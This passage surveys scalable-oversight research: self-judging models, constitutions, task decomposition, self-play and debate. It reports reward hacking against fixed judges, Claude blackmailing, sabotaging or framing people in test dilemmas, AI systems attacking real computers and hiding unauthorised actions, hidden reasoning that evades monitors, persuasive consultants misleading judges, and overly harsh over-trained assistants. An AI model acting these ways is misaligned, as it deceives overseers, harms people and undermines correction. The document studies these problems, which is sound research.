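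Yuan and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Their model became a better judge without new grading examples, as one would expect if the ability to judge comes with the ability to follow instructions. But its skill depended heavily on human rankings and on one particular wording, as the sceptics would predict.

Cao and colleagues list three known biases of language-model judges: position bias, verbosity bias (a preference for long answers) and self-enhancement bias (a preference for the judge's own writing). They also report that powerful models such as GPT-4 agree with human evaluators about as often as humans agree with each other. But high agreement doesn't make a judge safe to train on, because training reinforces whatever raises the grade, and even a small preference for length is consistently rewarded thousands of times.

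Self-enhancement bias, a judge's preference for its own writing, matters most when the judge compares answers from different models. In self-rewarding, the judge writes all four candidates itself, so this general preference can't favour one over another, although it might still favour the most typical of the four. Verbosity bias can still favour the longer candidates, and answer length more than doubled in two rounds.

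### When the judge stands still

Cao and colleagues warn that a judge that barely changes during training can lead to reward hacking, because the model keeps getting better at earning high grades while the judge gets no better at spotting undeserved ones. They include self-rewarding among the methods at risk because its judging prompt stays fixed and it relies on general training to improve the judge. Yuan and colleagues say they don't know whether reward hacking occurs in their setup.

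Something very similar happened in Constitutional AI, where the preference model stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues found that with too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. People noticed the problem by reading the outputs and rewrote some of the principles by hand to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

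Meta-rewarding is meant to keep the judge improving by training it directly. The model writes several judgments of the same response and then, acting as a meta-judge, picks the best judgment. DPO trains the model on preferred and rejected examples of both judgments and responses. This addresses the complaint about a static judge, but the meta-judge is still the same model. If it is biased toward long answers, it will probably also favor judgments that reward length.

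Cao and colleagues mention other remedies, including updating the judge and the model in turn, as opponents, and checking answers with search engines or code interpreters. A code interpreter can catch errors that the model and its judge share. But its signal comes from outside the model, and the survey classes such signals as environment feedback.

### Constitutions in 2026

Anthropic still uses a much altered form of this approach. In *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, it explains that it has replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document giving reasons for the behaviour it wants, because it expects reasons to carry over better to new situations. Claude, Anthropic's model, uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses. People wrote the constitution, with advice from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Anthropic warns readers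 of a gap between what the document intends and how its models behave.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how far training of this kind carries over. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, keeping only transcripts in which a language-model judge found that the assistant had behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. Choosing transcripts with Anthropic's preference model worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think that both the preference model and Claude at the time had a poor sense of how to behave well in such situations. This is a serious problem for self-judging, because a model may be least reliable as a judge where its own behaviour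 most needs correcting.

Showing the model the standard helped a great deal. The researchers had Claude write advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, then reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite its response to fit. Training on these conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Without the final rewriting, the rate was 19%. The rewriting step, which closely resembles the critique and revision method of 2022, accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

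The advice data contained no cases of an AI facing its own dilemma, so the improvement had carried over to a kind of situation the data didn't cover. Training on this data also did better on a broader automated audit than training on imitations of the test, which could bring the test score almost as low with 28 times as much data. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can determine what models learn from later training. Two models that received identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the specification described in their earlier training documents.

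These are improvements in safety, and the training examples needed few human labels. But people wrote the standard, designed the tests and used the results to choose among versions of the data. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a judge that reads only a model's answers and written reasoning, whether a person or another copy of the model, will have less evidence.

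## Can decomposition and self-play extend supervision to tasks people cannot check?

A judge who cannot assess a whole piece of work may still be able to assess its parts. Factored cognition is the assumption that thinking tasks can be divided repeatedly into parts small enough to handle without knowing about the rest. Cao and colleagues describe a model that splits up a hard task, gives the parts to copies of itself that work independently, and merges their results.

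Some prompting methods use part of this idea. In least-to-most prompting, the model breaks a problem into simpler questions and answers them in order. Asked how long a cyclist needs for three laps of a 12-kilometre course at 18 kilometres an hour, it would first work out the distance (36 kilometres) and then the time (two hours). The parts aren't independent, because the model uses each answer to work out the next. Cao and colleagues report that showing a model how to break down easy problems may help it with harder ones.

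Iterated distillation and amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, turns decomposition into a training method. Suppose a model can summarise a page but not a book. In the amplification step, copies of the model summarise the pages, then summarise the summaries, until one summary covers the whole book. In the distillation step, developers train the model to produce that summary directly. The improved model then does the work of the copies in the next round, on something harder:

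$$M_{t+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(M_t))$$

In the original proposal, people supervised how the first tasks were split. Cao and colleagues think models could probably begin with little of this supervision.

### Summarising a book in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a version of amplification at OpenAI. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until it had one summary of the book. They did not take the last step of training a model to summarise a book in one go.

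People supplied the training signal by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two summaries by the model. The researchers used these labels, about 100,000 in all, for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Decomposition reduced the time needed for each label. A labeler took over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. In the same total time, labelers could have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

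Two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's summaries out of seven. The best model got a six on over 5% of its summaries and a five on over 15%. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores, but they were much better on average. Labelers complained that the model confused characters and missed the point of a story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The experiment made a model more helpful on a task that is slow to check, but it needed a lot of human feedback.

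### When does splitting a task work?

Cao and colleagues list three conditions for amplification: splitting a task must also split its difficulty, errors must not accumulate, and enough of the work must run in parallel. They say these conditions are hard to prove or disprove and call for more experiments.

The book experiment shows how a task can remain difficult after it is split. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also note that a theme such as growing resentment can build up through small details, none of them important enough to include in a chapter summary. Because a program divided the text, the experiment did not test whether a model can find a good way to divide a task, which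 may be the hardest part.

Errors also accumulated. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single level. Above the lowest level, labelers compared each summary with the summaries it was based on rather than with the book, so once the marriage proposal was in a summary, labelers at higher levels had no reason to object to it.

Some arithmetic shows how fast errors can build up and how much voting can help. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, it completes all of them with probability

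$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Now let three independent answers vote on each step. The vote is right when at least two of them are:

$$0.99^3 + 3(0.99)^2(0.01) \approx 0.9997, \qquad 0.9997^{100} \approx 0.97$$

The chance of success depends heavily on whether the errors in the three answers are independent. If the 1% consists of steps that the model always gets wrong, all three answers will be wrong on those steps and the chance of success stays at 37%.

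Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on a much longer task. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, chose each move, with only the strategy, the previous move and the current position in view. The system sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, the right answer wins with probability

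$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With p at 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks need few extra votes. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong roughly once in 1,000 answers, so Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

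The errors were not entirely independent. On some steps the model was wrong unusually often, for no apparent reason, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers often came from confused reasoning, and that discarding them reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

The Towers of Hanoi is a very favourable case. The researchers put a complete strategy in every prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Each move has a short answer that a program can compare exactly, and the position of the disks shows everything needed to work out the next move. The researchers also knew the correct moves, which they used to estimate the error rate and choose k. Few of these advantages would apply to a research project, where someone has to decide what the steps are. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues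 had models propose ways to divide long multiplications and vote on the proposals, with promising results.

Whether subtasks can run in parallel seems to matter least. The puzzle's moves have to happen in order, although the votes on one move can happen at the same time. Cao and colleagues consider the delay from sequential work minor because models are fast.

Cao and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that models acting as agents still struggled with tasks that take people several hours. This is out of date, as by late 2026 agents often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a full day. It is now more urgent to find ways to check such work, since a person may need a long time to review it.

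### Playing against an earlier self

In decomposition, copies of a model cooperate. In self-play, they compete. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method known as SPIN. It starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and reuses the same data:

1. The current model answers prompts from the fine-tuning data.
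2. Each of its answers forms a preference pair with the answer in the data, which always counts as the better one.
3. The researchers train the model on these pairs.
4. The updated model writes the losing answers for the next round.

For a prompt x with reference answer y and model answer y′, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y|x)} - \lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'|x)}\right)\right]$$

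where p_θt is the model from the previous round, λ controls how far the new model can move from it, and ℓ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the DPO loss with the winner fixed in advance. In one example, the prompt asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The starting model invents exact percentages, while the reference answer says that it has no current data. After one round, the model describes the options without made-up figures.

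Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 50,000 prompts. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with especially large gains in mathematics and on a test of common misconceptions. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78, so the method improved both accuracy and helpfulness. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the data added less than one point to the benchmark average. SPIN probably did better because it also trained the model on its own mistakes.

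The gains shrank each round, from 2.66 points in the first to 1.32 in the second and close to zero by the last. The method has a built-in ceiling. Under ideal training, each round changes the model's distribution of answers to

$$p_{t+1}(y|x) \propto p_t(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

SPIN lowers the probability of any answer that the model gives more often than it appears in the data, regardless of quality. It treats the model's answer as the loser even when that answer is better than the reference. Training converges only when the model's answers match the data, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the method can achieve.

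SPIN therefore needs a source of good answers. Chen and colleagues describe the reference answers as human, but the ones in their experiments came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models had generated. The experiment needed no new human writing, but it relied on another developer's models, and the survey would normally class that as behaviour imitation.

Games whose rules determine the winner, such as Go, do not have this limit. Cao and colleagues describe a word game of this kind, in which one player tries to get the other to say a secret word unknowingly. Models that played it against themselves also got better at general reasoning, although they had first learned to play by imitating a stronger model.

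A model can also write its own training problems. In *SeRL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with 500 mathematics problems, without using their answers. The model wrote new problems in the same style, and majority votes among its own answers determined the rewards. After three rounds, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 47.6% to 52.6%. One round of training on 7,500 problems with true answers gave 49.7%, against 48.6% for one round of *SeRL*, so part of *SeRL*'s final lead came from longer training. On a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, training with true answers still worked better, with 36.1% against 35.1%. Fang and colleagues also had to remove problems on which the model's answers agreed too much or too little, and without this filter they observed reward hacking.

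### Why honesty might win a debate

Debate brings back a judge but gives the judge an easier job. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them said the most useful true things. Each model is trained to win. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the last point and doesn't have to think of any of them.

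The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support this claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers. A judge limited to quick computations can check an answer on its own only if the answer comes with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time. This class is believed to be much larger than the class of problems whose answers have short proofs.

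For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, when there are actually 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of these counts must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

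Debate resembles factored cognition in this respect, but it follows one branch of the argument instead of working through them all, so it could save a lot of human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for essentially the same class of problems, the judge needs to look at only a small part of the debate, an amount that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. The proof is about ideal debaters, so it doesn't tell us how much a person would need to read.

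The main objection is that a false argument may take too much work to expose. Bob wins the argument about primes because he can work out which half is wrong. Suppose Alice instead gives an argument of 1,000 steps with one subtle flaw. Bob may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the flaw. If the judge can check only one step, a step picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the flawed one. Researchers call this kind of argument obfuscated.

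Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced the prover-estimator protocol in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. One model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it doesn't have to point to the exact flaw. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites this work for its analysis of when debate stays sound despite such arguments. The protocol's guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and it is uncertain whether debates about real questions would meet them.

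### Experiments with weaker judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each debater argued for one of two answers over three rounds and could quote the story, and a tool checked whether the quotations were real. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

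| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate helped both kinds of judge, closing most of the gap with a model judge that could read the story, which scored 92.5%. Khan and colleagues also made debaters more persuasive by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that a model without the story found most convincing. This made judges more accurate because it helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

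The main limitation is that the judges were able to answer most of the questions but hadn't read the story, so a verified quotation helped by showing them part of it. A person judging a debate about advanced physics might see all the evidence and still not understand it.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) covered this other kind of gap. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, mostly with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It also beat a judge answering alone when the judge couldn't see a source text, but it had little or no advantage over a lone judge on the other tasks. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, because those other tasks are closer to the situation debate is meant for.

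Consultancy is also a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues point out, because the consultant is so often assigned the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can bring up that evidence. In a more realistic test, Kenton and colleagues let the model choose which answer to defend. Consultants convinced the judge about as often when they had chosen the wrong answer as when they had chosen the right one. With an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

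Neither team used the judge's verdicts to train the debaters, although Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method and debate's theoretical guarantees apply only to trained debaters. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that their judges did poorly because developers train models to answer questions much more than to judge debates. So the experiments may underestimate how well debate works, but they don't show that it can replace human labels. Both teams used known answers to measure how often the judges were right.

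### Criticizing the critics

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. Xinyu Lu is a joint first author of both this paper and the survey, Yaojie Lu is an author of both, and the two researchers belong to the same laboratory.

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice questions. Some answered directly. Others read two people's answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer, and others did the same with two critiques. In high-school mathematics, accuracy was 66% for those who answered directly, 83% for those who critiqued answers, 91% for those who critiqued critiques and 94% one level higher.

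Much of this improvement could come from the extra work, because people at the higher levels see everything that others have already done. A vote among five direct answers scored 82%. It is more relevant to compare judging critiques with voting among critiques, at the same total effort. Judging critiques led by zero to four percentage points across five tests of 64 questions each, so even the largest lead amounts to two or three questions. This is weak support for the idea that each level is easier than the one below.

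The results with AI answers are more encouraging for human oversight. On harder mathematics problems, people working alone got 44% right and Qwen2.5-72B got 63%. People who read the model's answers got 69%, and those who also read its critiques got 70%, so people could improve on the answers of a model that outperformed them. At the next level of critique, their accuracy fell to 66%. When the model critiqued without people, its accuracy barely changed, from 63% to 62% and then 64%. A smaller model improved from 52% to 65% on English reading questions, but Wen and colleagues conclude that current models have notable weaknesses in higher-order critique.

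### What else competition might teach

Cao and colleagues warn that adversarial self-play could produce more deceptive, persuasive and autonomous models, which people could use for political manipulation. Khan and colleagues' results give some reason to take this seriously. More persuasive models made judges more accurate only in debate, where an opponent could answer back. When a single consultant argued unopposed, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate.

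That opponent may be missing when people use the model. Irving and colleagues suggest that after training, a model can give its answer without a debate. This saves time if training has made the model reliably honest, but if it has mainly learned to convince a judge, its users will be in the same position as the judges in consultancy.
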